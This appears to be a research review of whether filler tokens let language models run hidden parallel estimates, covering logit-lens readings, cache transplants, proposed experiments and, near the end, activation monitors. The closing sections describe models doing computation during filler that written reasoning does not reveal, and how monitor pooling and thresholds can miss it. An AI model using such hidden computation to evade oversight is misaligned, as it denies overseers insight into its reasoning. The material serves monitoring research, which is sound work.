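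The contrast is also evidence against averaging as a general ability. To fit the equation results, error variance in the rounding model has to fall by 78%. The same fall would have raised DeepSeek V3's score on nested arithmetic from 16.7% to about 35%, but it scored 18%. If DeepSeek V3 does pool repeated attempts, either it does so only on some tasks, or nearly all its attempts at nested arithmetic go wrong in the same way.

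### The route from question to answer

To see how information could reach the answer, the team measured attention in DeepSeek V3 on 100 questions of the first kind (a recalled fact plus a number). With or without filler, 70 to 90% of the answer position's attention goes to the instructions and worked examples. Filler changes how the rest is divided.

Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that share falls to 3 or 4%, while the filler gets 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The filler positions give 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and late dots give about 20% to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from the question through the filler to the answer.

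Attention weights show where information could flow, not what it is or whether the model needs it. But the figures do say something about averaging. Suppose the answer position treated all dots alike. If ten dots get 13% of its attention, a hundred should get about 60%, because each new dot would match the query as well as the old ones. The measured share was 18%. So the model probably doesn't take an equal average over the whole row, and a few positions may get most of the weight. (The figure is an average over many heads, though. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to ten dots has little more to give to a hundred.)

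The attention between dots could also make their errors more alike, because a later dot can read an earlier dot's estimate.

### Tungsten plus carbon

The clearest readings come from questions that require the model to recall two atomic numbers and add them. The team ran DeepSeek V3 on 1,000 such questions with ten dots as filler, and it answered 244 correctly. They applied the logit lens at every layer and position, ignored non-number tokens, and checked whether the top-ranked number was the first atomic number (74 for tungsten), the second (6 for carbon) or the sum (80). The table shows the single layer and position where each value was easiest to read, using only the questions the model got right.

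| Value | Best place to read it | How often it was the top number |
|---|---|---|
| First number | The "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first number is strongest at the start of the filler, on the label that introduces the dots, and the second further along. The two appear at almost the same depth, so the model doesn't seem to finish recalling one before it starts recalling the other. The sum appears about eight layers later, just before the output. The team saw the same general layout with fifty dots, with counting as filler, and in Kimi K2.

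The model seems to divide the computation here, doing two lookups in different places and joining them in a later step. Simple hidden ensemble inference would put 80, or numbers near it, at many of the dots. If the model averages anything here, it is more likely averaging several readings of 74 or of 6.

When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the two atomic numbers were still readable but the right sum was missing. The survival of the atomic numbers is the more useful finding, because the lens shows roughly what the model is about to output near the last layer, and a wrong answer therefore almost guarantees that the right sum isn't there. When the team pooled the readings over the whole filler, as their unsupervised decoding method does, both atomic numbers were among the top two for 34% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. The figure is higher for wrong answers partly because the sum no longer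 takes up one of the top places.

So on this task the model mostly recalls the facts and then fails to add them. That weakens the case for averaging, because pooling many readings of a fact does little good if the model already recalled it correctly. The model could still pool several attempts at the sum, since the filler positions sometimes hold it. In the pooled readings, the right sum was among the top two numbers for 22% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. But the sum emerges mainly in the last layers, so few layers remain for combining several attempts.

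In the letter task, unlike in addition, the model sometimes fails to recall the fact it needs, here the capital. When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong letter, the right capital was among the top two decoded words 48% of the time, compared with 58% when it gave the right letter. In Kimi K2 the figures were 42% and 58%. Repeated attempts at recall could therefore help, as long as the model takes a vote and not a mean. That makes the letter task a better place than addition to look for the kind of internal vote that the reader of the Redwood Research blog imagined.

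### How far to trust these readings

If the dots held rough sums in layer 45 in a format that doesn't line up with the model's output vocabulary, the logit lens would miss them. It would also miss anything the model represents through its attention pattern, and it is unreliable in early layers. These limits matter because a strong argument against averaging on this task is that the sum becomes readable only in late layers.

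As a check, Brauer and colleagues repeated the reading with a Jacobian lens, which accounts for how changing a vector would, on average, affect a much later layer. Each of the three values was still easiest to read at the same layer and position, and the percentages differed by at most two points. But the Jacobian lens also translates vectors into tokens, so it has the same main blind spot.

The other reservation is that the team used compressed versions of the models, which store most weights with only four bits each, to fit them on a few graphics processors. Filler still helped these versions. The team also repeated the DeepSeek V3 readings on the same 1,000 questions with the official 8-bit version. The first number and the sum were again easiest to read at the same positions, but the best position for the second number moved four places later, a large shift among only ten dots. The model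 probably has no fixed dot for the second number, even if that number tends to be stored later than the first. The team didn't repeat the transplants with the 8-bit version.

### Filler compared with written reasoning

For the equations, the team compared the readings with no filler, with 25 dots, and with written steps, using 500 problems for each condition. In one example, the successive values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

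Without filler, all the values appear at the answer position, with the earlier ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it. With dots, the values appear across the filler, in the same layer order as without filler. The model therefore seems to spread its ordinary single pass across the dots rather than imitate a written solution. This agrees with the argument in *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* that filler adds no extra sequential steps.

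This finding fits hidden ensemble inference best. If several dots each go through 100, 79 and 158 independently, the model has several attempts at the same chain, and a later layer could combine them. The equations also had the largest gain. But the maps combine 500 problems, and they would look much the same if the attempts all made identical mistakes, if one dot calculated 79 and the others copied it, or if the values sat at different dots in different problems. Brauer and colleagues call the comparison a visual one on a single task, and don't claim that filler and written reasoning use distinct algorithms.

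### Transplanting the cache

To test whether the answer depends on these values, the team ran DeepSeek V3 on a donor question and a target question, then replaced the target's cache at the filler positions with the donor's. They left everything else in the target's run unchanged, including the question.

Suppose the donor question is Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) and the target question is the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). After the transplant, the target question is still about silicon, but the dots hold what the model computed about Mozart. If the answer depends on the dots, 128 should become more likely.

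On 500 pairs of this kind with a hundred dots, the donor's answer rose after the swap from 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In 13% of pairs it reached first place, so the model gave the donor's answer. This happened in 22% of the pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly.

The equations gave a similar result for a calculated value. In 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but different values for the middle variable, the transplant raised the donor's answer from 236th place to 15th. It changed the model's output in about 35% of pairs, to the donor's answer in only 6% and to some third number in the other 28% or so.

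The third numbers could help tell the accounts apart. If the model takes the mean of what the dots hold and what it still reads directly from the question, many of these numbers should lie between the target's answer and the donor's. A vote would mostly produce one answer or the other, and a damaged calculation could produce almost anything.

### Moving one number at a time

The most detailed transplants again used sums of two atomic numbers, this time with fifty dots. The dots, the label and other surrounding tokens made up 53 filler positions. The team marked a position as holding the first number if, in some layer, that number ranked highest in more than 15% of correctly answered questions. Twelve positions met this threshold for the first number and sixteen for the second, and a position could meet it for both.

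They then paired questions that differed in only one of the two elements. For example, the donor question could be tungsten plus carbon (80) and the target question iron plus carbon (32). Carbon is the same in both, so any shift towards 80 has to come from the first number. The table shows how many places the donor's answer rose from about 90th, and how often it became the output.

| Positions copied from the donor | Places gained | Donor's answer given |
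|---|---|---|
| **First number differs (405 pairs)** | | |
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| The 12 that hold it | 65 | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| **Second number differs (436 pairs)** | | |
| All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| The 16 that hold it | 49 | 1.1% |
| The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Twelve positions produce 93% of the rise that all 53 produce, and for the second number, sixteen positions produce 85%. The remaining positions have little effect, so the lens readings identify positions that the model uses. This result also counts against a simple average over the whole filler, in which the other 41 positions should matter more than the twelve.

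By the stricter measure of outright swaps, the twelve marked positions account for only about 60% of the effect for the first number and 40% for the second. Copying them produced about 18 swaps for the first number, compared with 30 when the team copied all 53 positions, and the counts for the second were about 5 and 12. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the other positions add something once the main ones already favour the donor. A pool of evidence would behave this way, since a few weak pieces of evidence can change a close result but can't decide it alone. So would a calculation that works better when all its inputs agree.

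The filler positions influence the answer but don't fully determine it. Even when the whole filler comes from the donor, the model rarely switches to the donor's answer. The answer position still attends a little to the target's own question, so the model can partly recompute the answer or receive conflicting information.

The team took all the pairs from questions that the model had answered correctly with filler, and it would have answered some of these correctly without any. The transplants show what the model relies on when filler is present, which may differ from what makes filler useful. This detailed map also covers the task where DeepSeek V3 gained only three points. For the equations, where it gained thirty, the team transplanted only the filler as a whole.

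### One value at a dozen positions

The evidence from two-fact addition favours the view that the model divides the computation across the filler. The two atomic numbers tend to be in different positions, each affects the answer separately, and the model adds them near the end. But dividing the work doesn't explain why a single number occupies a dozen positions when one would be enough. There are at least three possible explanations.

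The twelve positions could hold repeated estimates. The model would look up tungsten's atomic number separately at each position, so most might hold 74 while a few held 73 or 76, and a later layer would combine them. This would be hidden ensemble inference inside a divided computation, because the model would average or vote on the estimates for each part before joining the parts.

The positions could instead form a spread code, in which none holds the whole number and the model recovers 74 only from all of them together. The lens readings make an extreme version of this unlikely. The lens uses the same output matrix at every position and often finds the complete number at a single one, which it couldn't do if each position held only a fragment. A weaker version remains possible, because a position passed the team's test if the number ranked first in more than 15% of questions. Some of the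 twelve positions may therefore hold only faint evidence that becomes useful when the model adds it up.

They could instead be copies, with one position looking up 74 and later positions picking it up through attention. The late dots do attend to earlier dots, so this is possible. Copies could make a value easier for the answer position to find, or strengthen it relative to everything else an attention head reads. They couldn't correct a mistake in the original lookup, because every copy would repeat it.

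The transplants can't distinguish between these readings because they replace all twelve positions at once. Whether the positions hold twelve estimates, twelve fragments or twelve copies, the transplant would carry the donor's number into the target. The model usually has the right atomic numbers even when its answer is wrong, which makes repeated estimates less useful on this task but doesn't show that they are absent.

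The maps also can't show whether the positions hold copies or independent estimates, because they give a separate percentage for each position. Suppose two dots each show the right number in half of the questions. The maps would be identical in either case. Copies should both be right in the same half of the questions, while independent estimates should both be right in only a quarter, with at least one right in three quarters.

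## Testing whether positions hold repeated estimates of one value

DeepSeek V3 seems to keep a single number at a dozen filler positions. This is hidden ensemble inference only if the estimates at those positions have at least partly different errors and a later step combines them. Separate estimates don't help if the model reads only one of them. An experiment can confirm one condition without confirming the other, so testing the hypothesis takes several experiments.

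| Test | Repeated estimates | Copies of one result | Divided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a guess at each position | Same quantity, partly different errors | Same quantity, same errors | Different quantities |
| Remove some positions | Accuracy falls gradually | Little change while a copy remains | Accuracy collapses if a needed part goes |
| Overwrite all positions with the contents of one | Accuracy falls to that of a single estimate | No change | The answer breaks |
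| Swap some positions to a conflicting number | Answer follows the majority or the mean | Same, or follows one copy | Depends on which positions change |
| Draw many answers from one cached run | Answers match the mix of guesses | Answers cluster on the copied result | Wrong answers trace back to one wrong part |

Brauer et al. and Baherwani et al. have looked closely inside filler positions, but neither group ran any of these tests in full. Brauer et al. came closest with their transplants, but they never replaced only some of the positions that held the same number.

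### Comparing the mistakes

The systems of equations make a good test case because the model has to calculate an intermediate value. Given bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, it needs cad = 79 to find that 2cad − 29 is 129. Suppose a researcher decodes a guess for cad at twelve positions. If one position wrongly calculated 82 and the rest copied it, all twelve guesses should be 82. If each position calculated cad separately, the guesses should sometimes disagree, with 79 at some positions and 82 or 77 at others.

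Imperfect decoding can produce the same disagreement. Suppose all twelve positions hold exact copies of 79, and a probe misreads each one 20% of the time, at random. For any two positions, it will read both correctly on 64% of problems and only one correctly on 32%, just as if the positions held independent estimates. Researchers could train two probes on separate sets of problems and apply both to the same position. Any disagreement must come from the probes, although similar probes may also misread a vector in the same way.

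The choice of layer matters too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, layers tend to partly cancel what the previous layer added. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the "202" in 1,808,202, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". A wrong guess at a filler position could also be a temporary candidate, so researchers should check that it lasts until the layers where the answer position reads the filler.

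Baherwani et al. probed Qwen3-235B's filler vectors as the model counted the variables in a piece of code. A probe that read the average of all the filler vectors predicted the right answer up to 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but a probe on a single position detected no meaningful signal. It is therefore unlikely that most positions held a full copy of the answer. They may have held faint estimates of the answer or different fragments of it. The averaged probe may also have relied on general hints, such as the length of the code, since it reached 57% without any filler.

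### Removing positions and overwriting them

If a researcher blocks the answer position's attention to six of the twelve positions, each attention head spreads the freed weight over everything else it attends to, including the question and the worked examples. The six remaining positions then contribute less to the answer than all twelve did, so accuracy could fall even if every position held a copy of the same estimate.

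Overwriting largely avoids this problem. The researcher copies one position's value vectors in the KV cache over those of the other eleven, but leaves the keys unchanged because they determine how much attention each position gets. The model still reads twelve positions, but they now all hold the same estimate. This changes nothing if the positions already held copies, but if they held separate estimates, the model loses the benefit of combining them.

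In the rounding model with an error correlation of 0.2, overwriting would lower accuracy from 67% to 38%, a drop that would be easy to detect with a few hundred problems. With a correlation of 0.75, about the highest that can explain Opus 4.5's gain on competition problems, accuracy would fall only from 43% to 38%, and detecting the drop would take a thousand problems or more.

Overwriting a position may also destroy information other than the number. Problems on which all twelve positions already agree serve as a control, because overwriting shouldn't change the number there. Any loss of accuracy on these problems must have another cause.

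The same procedure can show whether a probe's readings are accurate. Suppose the probe reads 82 at one position and 79 at the other eleven. The researcher copies the contents of the position that read 82 into all twelve. The answer should move from 129 towards 135 if that position holds 82, and stay at 129 if it holds 79 and the probe misread it.

### Why changing one position at a time can miss a vote

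Redundancy makes such experiments easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with a simple circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third. A researcher can break one component by giving it values from a run on a different prompt, or start with the run on the different prompt and restore one component's original values. These procedures can give opposite impressions of the same circuit. The last row of the table extends their example to a vote.

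| How the parts combine | Break one part | Restore one part |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B are needed | Answer lost | No change |
| Either A or B is enough | No change | Answer restored |
| Majority of twelve | No change | No change |

If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, breaking A alone changes nothing because B still works. But restoring A after both are broken brings back the whole answer. A researcher who only breaks components one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

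Both procedures can miss a majority vote. If all twelve positions hold 79, changing one to 89 still leaves eleven votes for 79, and if all twelve hold 89, restoring one to 79 still leaves eleven votes for 89. A count of changed answers would show no effect, though a graded measure, such as the probability of the right answer, might show a small one. The null result from patching one filler position in Qwen3-235B is therefore no evidence against a vote.

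Restoring a position can also make it seem more important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a component in a late layer also restores everything it has received from earlier layers. The last dot in a row may already contain an average of the estimates from the dots before it. If restoring that dot alone brought back the answer, one position might appear to have done the whole computation.

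### Swapping some of the positions

Changing several positions at once can show how the model combines them. In an example with invented numbers, a target question has cad = 79 and the answer 129. A donor question has the same arithmetic but bec = 55, so cad = 89 and the answer is 149. Twelve filler positions hold cad, and the researcher copies some of them, chosen at random, from the donor's cache into the target's.

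| Positions swapped | Model averages | Model takes a vote | Model reads one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | 129 | 129 |
| 3 | 134 | 129 | 149 in 25% of trials, otherwise 129 |
| 6 | 139 | tie | 149 in 50% of trials, otherwise 129 |
| 9 | 144 | 149 | 149 in 75% of trials, otherwise 129 |
| 12 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

With three positions swapped, for example, the mean is (9 × 79 + 3 × 89) / 12 = 81.5, and 2 × 81.5 − 29 = 134. No single position held a number that leads to 134, so a run of such intermediate answers would be strong evidence for averaging. If the model took a majority vote, the answer would switch suddenly when about half the positions were swapped. If the model read only one position, the answer would change if, and only if, that position was among those randomly chosen for swapping.

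Real results would be less clear, since even swapping the entire filler on such equations rarely made DeepSeek V3 give the donor's answer. Researchers should therefore measure how far the model's score for 149 rises relative to its score for 129. If the model pools the positions, each swap should raise this relative score a little, whereas if it reads only one position, a single swap should produce nearly the whole rise.

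This test shows whether the model combines the positions but not whether combining them helps. A model that averages twelve copies of one estimate would respond to the swaps just as a model that averages twelve separate estimates would. Only comparing the errors or running the overwriting test can distinguish the two.

### Later layers that compensate for damage

Removing a component can also mislead because networks partly compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model while it completed factual statements. When they disabled layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more to the model's original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored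 about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The network has restored the other 0.3. In the experiments, the amount restored varied widely between heads and between words, and sometimes exceeded the loss. Possibly 30% of the restoration came from a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. Removing one head's output tends to shrink the vector, and the rescaling enlarges what is left, so no other component has to compensate for this part.

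More recently, Patrawala's team found that when they removed one layer's contribution, the next layer tended to add some of it back. They caution that this may have nothing to do with the cancelling they saw in normal runs. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small transformer on number sequences, corrupted some of the input numbers, and then restored the original vectors at one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. A few layers later, restoring an intact position had the larger effect. They saw a similar shift in larger pretrained models.

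If filler positions behave like this, damaging them only at an early layer may understate their importance, because intact positions can supply the missing information in later layers. Researchers can prevent this by letting the model process all the filler and then editing the cache at every layer. The other filler positions can no longer react, so only the answer position can compensate. Making the same edit while the model is still processing the filler would show how much the filler positions compensate for one another.

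Compensation by a backup can also look like an ensemble, whose members contribute in every run. A backup contributes mainly after something else fails. If a model stays accurate after losing six positions, researchers still need to show that the remaining six affected the answer before the loss.

### Networks trained to hold an ensemble

A test is more convincing if it first works on a network known to contain an ensemble. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues built one inside a single image classifier in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020). During training, the network received several different images at once and had to label each one separately. At test time, they gave it several copies of the same image and averaged its predictions. The design added only 0.03% to the number of parameters, and the predictions differed from one another as much as those of separately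 trained networks.

The different training images were essential. When the team gave a network several outputs but only one shared image, the outputs were nearly identical on every test image. Filler positions are closer to this shared-image network, since they all process the same question with the same weights.

These two networks could serve as controls. A method for comparing errors should find separate estimates in the first and near copies in the second. If the method can't distinguish the two networks, a negative result in DeepSeek V3 would mean little. A closer control would be a small transformer in which each dot receives its own noisy reading of a number and the model must output the true value. The best strategy is to average across positions, and the researchers know the error in each reading in advance.

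It may take little to make parallel estimates differ. When Chen and colleagues trained parallel streams with short learned prefixes, starting the prefixes at random values was enough to prevent identical predictions. The method also worked on Qwen-2.5, an already trained model, when they froze its main weights and trained only small additions. Ordinary weights can therefore produce estimates worth combining. But the team also trained the part that combines the estimates, which nobody does for filler positions.

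*Thoughtbubbles* (Liu, Murty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using extra positions within one text. Its transformer can split a token's vector into several partway through the network, and later layers process each one separately. At the end, the model averages the predictions from these vectors or, in the largest version, the vectors themselves. The weights come from learned scores.

The model was trained only to predict the next word, yet it learned to split more often where that word was uncertain. With 1.9 billion parameters and half the training text, it predicted new text better than an ordinary transformer of the same size (a perplexity of 12.7 against 15.0, where lower is better). Smaller versions also beat a model that duplicated every token's vector at the start.

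Training on ordinary text prediction can teach a network to use extra vectors and average the results if the architecture has a built-in way to do so. The better scores don't show that the split vectors hold separate estimates, because the vectors can attend to each other and could also compute different parts of the prediction. An ordinary transformer has no averaging step at the output, so it would have to learn to average in its attention heads.

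### Drawing many answers from one run

Among the filler studies, the result closest to evidence of multiple candidates comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Baherwani's team used it to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication and arithmetic, and let the model write its own filler before each answer. Training improved pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, but hardly changed pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right.

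The team speculates that filler lets the model explore several candidate answers within one pass. They say they have no direct evidence for this, and that more variety between attempts would be enough to explain the result. More variety can raise pass@8 without changing pass@1. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

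The training method may have encouraged this variety by giving extra weight to problems that few attempts had solved, which favours solving more problems at least occasionally. Filler also contributed little. On multiplication, sampling with self-written filler raised pass@8 by only about one point over sampling without filler. In a later test on 10,000 problems, a model trained to use random numbers as filler scored 73.3% with its own filler and 73.2% with none.

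Even if the result is correct, it only weakly supports hidden ensemble inference. If the model combined its candidates internally, its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) should rise. A higher pass@8 alone would suggest, at most, that the model holds several candidates without combining them.

Baherwani's team proposes testing their idea by drawing many answers from the same cached filler. For a one-token answer, these draws only estimate the probabilities the model already gives, and a model can be unsure between two answers without holding them at different positions. A more useful test would compare eight answers drawn from one cached filler with eight that each follow a newly written filler. If the first set contains the right answer nearly as often as the second, one run already carries most of the variety. If it does so much less often, the variety comes from writing different filler.

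They could then check whether the answers sampled from one cache match the guesses decoded at its positions. If 60% of the positions hold 79 and 30% hold 82, a model that combines them by voting should give most of its probability to 129 and much of the rest to 135.

Another way to get variety is to add noise inside the network. You, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, using models that reason by feeding vectors back into themselves instead of writing words. Without random word choices, these models would reason the same way on every run, so the researchers switched off random units or added random numbers to the vectors. One model solved 44.5% of GSM8K problems without noise and 64.9% at least once in sixteen noisy runs. Another rose only from 37.5% to 39.7%, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

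Adding noise could also directly test whether a model averages across filler positions. Suppose the number stored at each of twelve positions is given a random error, either independent for each position or the same for all. If the model averages the positions equally, independent errors should shift the result only 29% as much as a shared error of the same size, because they partly cancel (1/√12 ≈ 0.29). If it reads only one position, both kinds of error should shift the result by the same amount.

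### Several candidates in one vector

A single vector could hold several candidates at once, which researchers call superposition. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for this in models that reason with vectors. They first tested QwQ-32B, an already trained reasoning model, with a method that blends the most likely next words into one input. Replacing the blend with its most likely word hardly changed the model's internal vectors. But one word usually dominated the blend, so there was little uncertainty to preserve.

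They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, to answer logic questions using six vectors as intermediate steps. Researchers had designed the questions so that following several paths at once would help. The model got 99.0% right with the vectors and 96.6% without them. Its internal activity pointed to the final answer from the first step, so it had apparently found a shortcut.

Only small models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates. In a two-layer model, the vectors put weight on both the correct next step and wrong steps that were also possible. Accuracy was 94.5% with the vectors and 13.8% without them. With twelve layers, the vectors no longer helped, and accuracy was 61.6% with them and 63.0% without.

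These results don't directly test filler. Feeding a vector back into the bottom of the network allows further sequential steps, which a filler dot can't provide. A model could also commit to a single candidate in each vector and still take a vote across positions. The team attributes the loss of superposition partly to ordinary language training, after which models settle on one word in their last layers. This wouldn't prevent averaging across filler, because the model would have to combine its estimates before those layers.

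The shortcuts are more relevant because the fine-tuned GPT-2 learned to do without several parallel paths even though its training was designed to encourage them. Ordinary language training does less to encourage models to estimate the same number separately several times, so having room to do this isn't enough to show that large models do it.

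## Building probes and monitors for information spread over positions

Reading a model's written reasoning, an easy way to check how it reached an answer, reveals nothing about computation done over dots. In an example of why this could matter, Baherwani and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the product was odd. Opus wrote "N/A" for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with a count to 100 as filler, and it was no less accurate on the other problems with the count. Because the count was the same for every question, reading it could not show whether the model was checking for odd products.

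The effect was small under harder conditions. When the rule was to write "N/A" if the product left a remainder of 2 after division by 3, filler raised Opus's score only from 8.7% to 10.0%. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from never writing "N/A" for odd products to doing so 98.8% of the time, but its accuracy on the other problems fell from 69% to 52%. Whether a product is odd depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied, so Qwen could probably have worked this out without filler, and the filler may just have made it follow the instruction. The team doesn't claim that filler would let a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

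A monitor has to read the model's internal vectors to find such computation. An *activation monitor* does this while the model runs. It usually gives each text a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

### Which positions and layers to read

A monitor that covers only obvious filler would miss hidden work done at other tokens. Researchers know which tokens are filler in an experiment, but nobody labels them in ordinary use, and a model could in principle do hidden work at any token, such as a full stop or part of a stock phrase. There is little evidence so far that models do this in normal prose. Baherwani's team tried several rewards to train Qwen3-235B to work on a second maths question while it wrote about the first, and it never learned to.

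Relying on one fixed position is also risky. In DeepSeek V3, the best dot for reading the second of two atomic numbers moved four places when Brauer and colleagues switched from a compressed version of the model to the official one. A probe trained on the best dot in one version could miss the number in the other, while a probe that reads the whole row of dots would be less affected.

The middle and later layers are usually the most informative. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that readings from roughly the first third of a model's layers were noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and that in the last few layers the readings switched to the word the model was about to write. Brauer's team reads only layers 30 to 60 of DeepSeek V3 for similar reasons.

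Brauer's team needed about 50 megabytes per question to store the vectors from every layer. The vector from one layer at one position takes only about 14 kilobytes, so a monitor for millions of conversations will probably read only one or a few layers.

### One position, a mean, a maximum or a learned weighting

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and h₁ to hₖ are the vectors at k positions, then

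w · (h₁ + … + hₖ)/k = (w · h₁ + … + w · hₖ)/k

so probing the average vector gives the same score as probing each position and averaging the scores. The variance formula for correlated estimates therefore applies to monitors as well. Here r is the correlation between the noise in the probe's scores at different positions, which can differ from the correlation between the model's own errors. Twelve exact copies of a number may sit among different unrelated content at each position, and averaging would then help the probe but not the model. A monitor that improves when it pools positions is therefore not evidence that the model pools them.

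Whether the mean is a good choice depends on which positions carry the signal. The *separation* is the gap between the average scores of texts with and without the target information, measured in standard deviations of a single score. For several ways of combining scores from 50 positions, the table shows the share of target texts that a monitor catches with false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. It assumes independent, normally distributed noise.

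| Method | Separation of 0.5 at all 50 positions | Separation of 4 at one position, none elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One position chosen at random | 3% | 3% |
| Mean | 89% | 4% |
| Maximum | 6% | 68% |
| Best fixed weights | 89% | 95% |

Averaging the scores works well for a weak signal that is present at every position, but it dilutes a strong signal at one position. Taking the maximum finds the strong signal but does little to detect the weak one, because it ignores 49 of the 50 scores.

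Learned weights can handle both cases if the signal stays in the same place. If the position with the strong signal changes from text to text, fixed weights do no better than the mean. The weights then have to depend on what each position contains, as in an attention head, and training such a probe requires more examples. A probe that takes all 50 vectors side by side is more flexible still, but in DeepSeek V3 it would have about 350,000 weights to learn.

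A related problem affects the Jacobian lens, the method Gurnee's team used to translate vectors into words. Researchers build the lens by averaging measurements from many positions, and some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the lens by grouping similar vectors and learning a weight for each group, instead of weighting all measurements equally. The learned weights mostly serve to discard the groups that give poor readings. A probe that pools scores across filler positions could have the same problem when a few positions are much noisier than the rest.

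### Setting the alarm threshold

To set the threshold, developers can run the monitor on harmless texts and choose a score that only 1% of them exceed. This takes many texts. With 1,000, only ten score above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

Suppose harmless texts score 0 on average at one position, with a standard deviation of 1, and the separation is 0.5. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.33. Target texts average 0.5, so a target text has to score 1.83 standard deviations above that average to set off the alarm, and only 3% do.

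Averaging 50 positions leaves the gap at 0.5 but reduces the noise. If the correlation r is 0.05, the standard deviation falls to 0.26 and the threshold to 0.61, and the monitor catches 34% of target texts. If r is 0.3, the standard deviation falls only to 0.56, and the monitor catches 8%.

| Positions averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 23% | 16% | 7% |
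| 50 | 89% | 34% | 8% |
| no limit | 100% | 46% | 8% |

At r = 0.3, almost all the benefit comes from the first ten positions, and improving the probe would help far more than adding filler tokens.

Even a 34% catch rate may not be useful if the target is rare. If one text in a thousand contains it, a million texts produce about 340 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in thirty is correct. A person, or a second monitor that uses more compute, then has to check them all.

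The threshold must also account for text length. Suppose a monitor uses the maximum score, and its threshold gives a 1% false-alarm rate on harmless texts with 50 positions. If the noise is independent, it would raise a false alarm on nearly 10% of harmless texts with 500 positions, because there are ten times as many chances for a high score. A monitor that uses the mean score would instead raise more false alarms on short texts, because their averages vary more.

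*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests Anthropic's Claude as a monitor of its own conversations. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. At a fixed 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates are measured against the classifier's labels, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. The monitor writes its assessment as text, so its performance is weak evidence of how well a probe would do.

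### Probing the filler in Qwen3-235B

When Qwen3-235B counted the variables in short pieces of code, Baherwani's team could read the answer from the average of about 100 filler vectors but not from a single position. The table shows how often linear probes applied to this average predicted the right answer at different layers. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Layer | Animal names | Fibonacci numbers | No filler |
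|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 59.3% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| 30 | 67.3% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| 45 | 60.7% | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| 60 | 65.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| 75 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| 90 | 69.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% |

At layer 0 the filler vectors are the same for every problem, so a probe can do no better than chance. From layer 15 on, the probe on animal names beat the no-filler probe by 9 to 21 points. Probing also worked better on animal names than on Fibonacci numbers, and animal names helped the model more on this task.

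All the percentages are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 problems. That would give each figure a standard error of about four points, so the 14-point advantage at layer 75 is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring layers may not be.

The layer where a probe scores highest isn't necessarily the best one to monitor. The team's patching experiment suggested that later positions have read most of what they need from the filler before layer 70, so the information the probe reads at layer 75 probably comes too late to help with the answer. A probe at layer 30 was right nearly as often, 67.3% of the time, and it reads the vectors while the model can still use them.

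We would expect noisy repeats to produce this contrast between one position and the average. Suppose each of 100 positions holds a faint estimate of the count and, for simplicity, that the probe gives a yes-or-no answer. If the pooled probe is right 69% of the time, a single position would be right 52% of the time with independent noise, 55% if the noise has a correlation of 0.05 between positions, and 61% if the correlation is 0.3. With 150 test problems, only the 61% would clearly differ from guessing. So if the positions hold repeats, the noise in the probe's scores must be only weakly correlated between positions.

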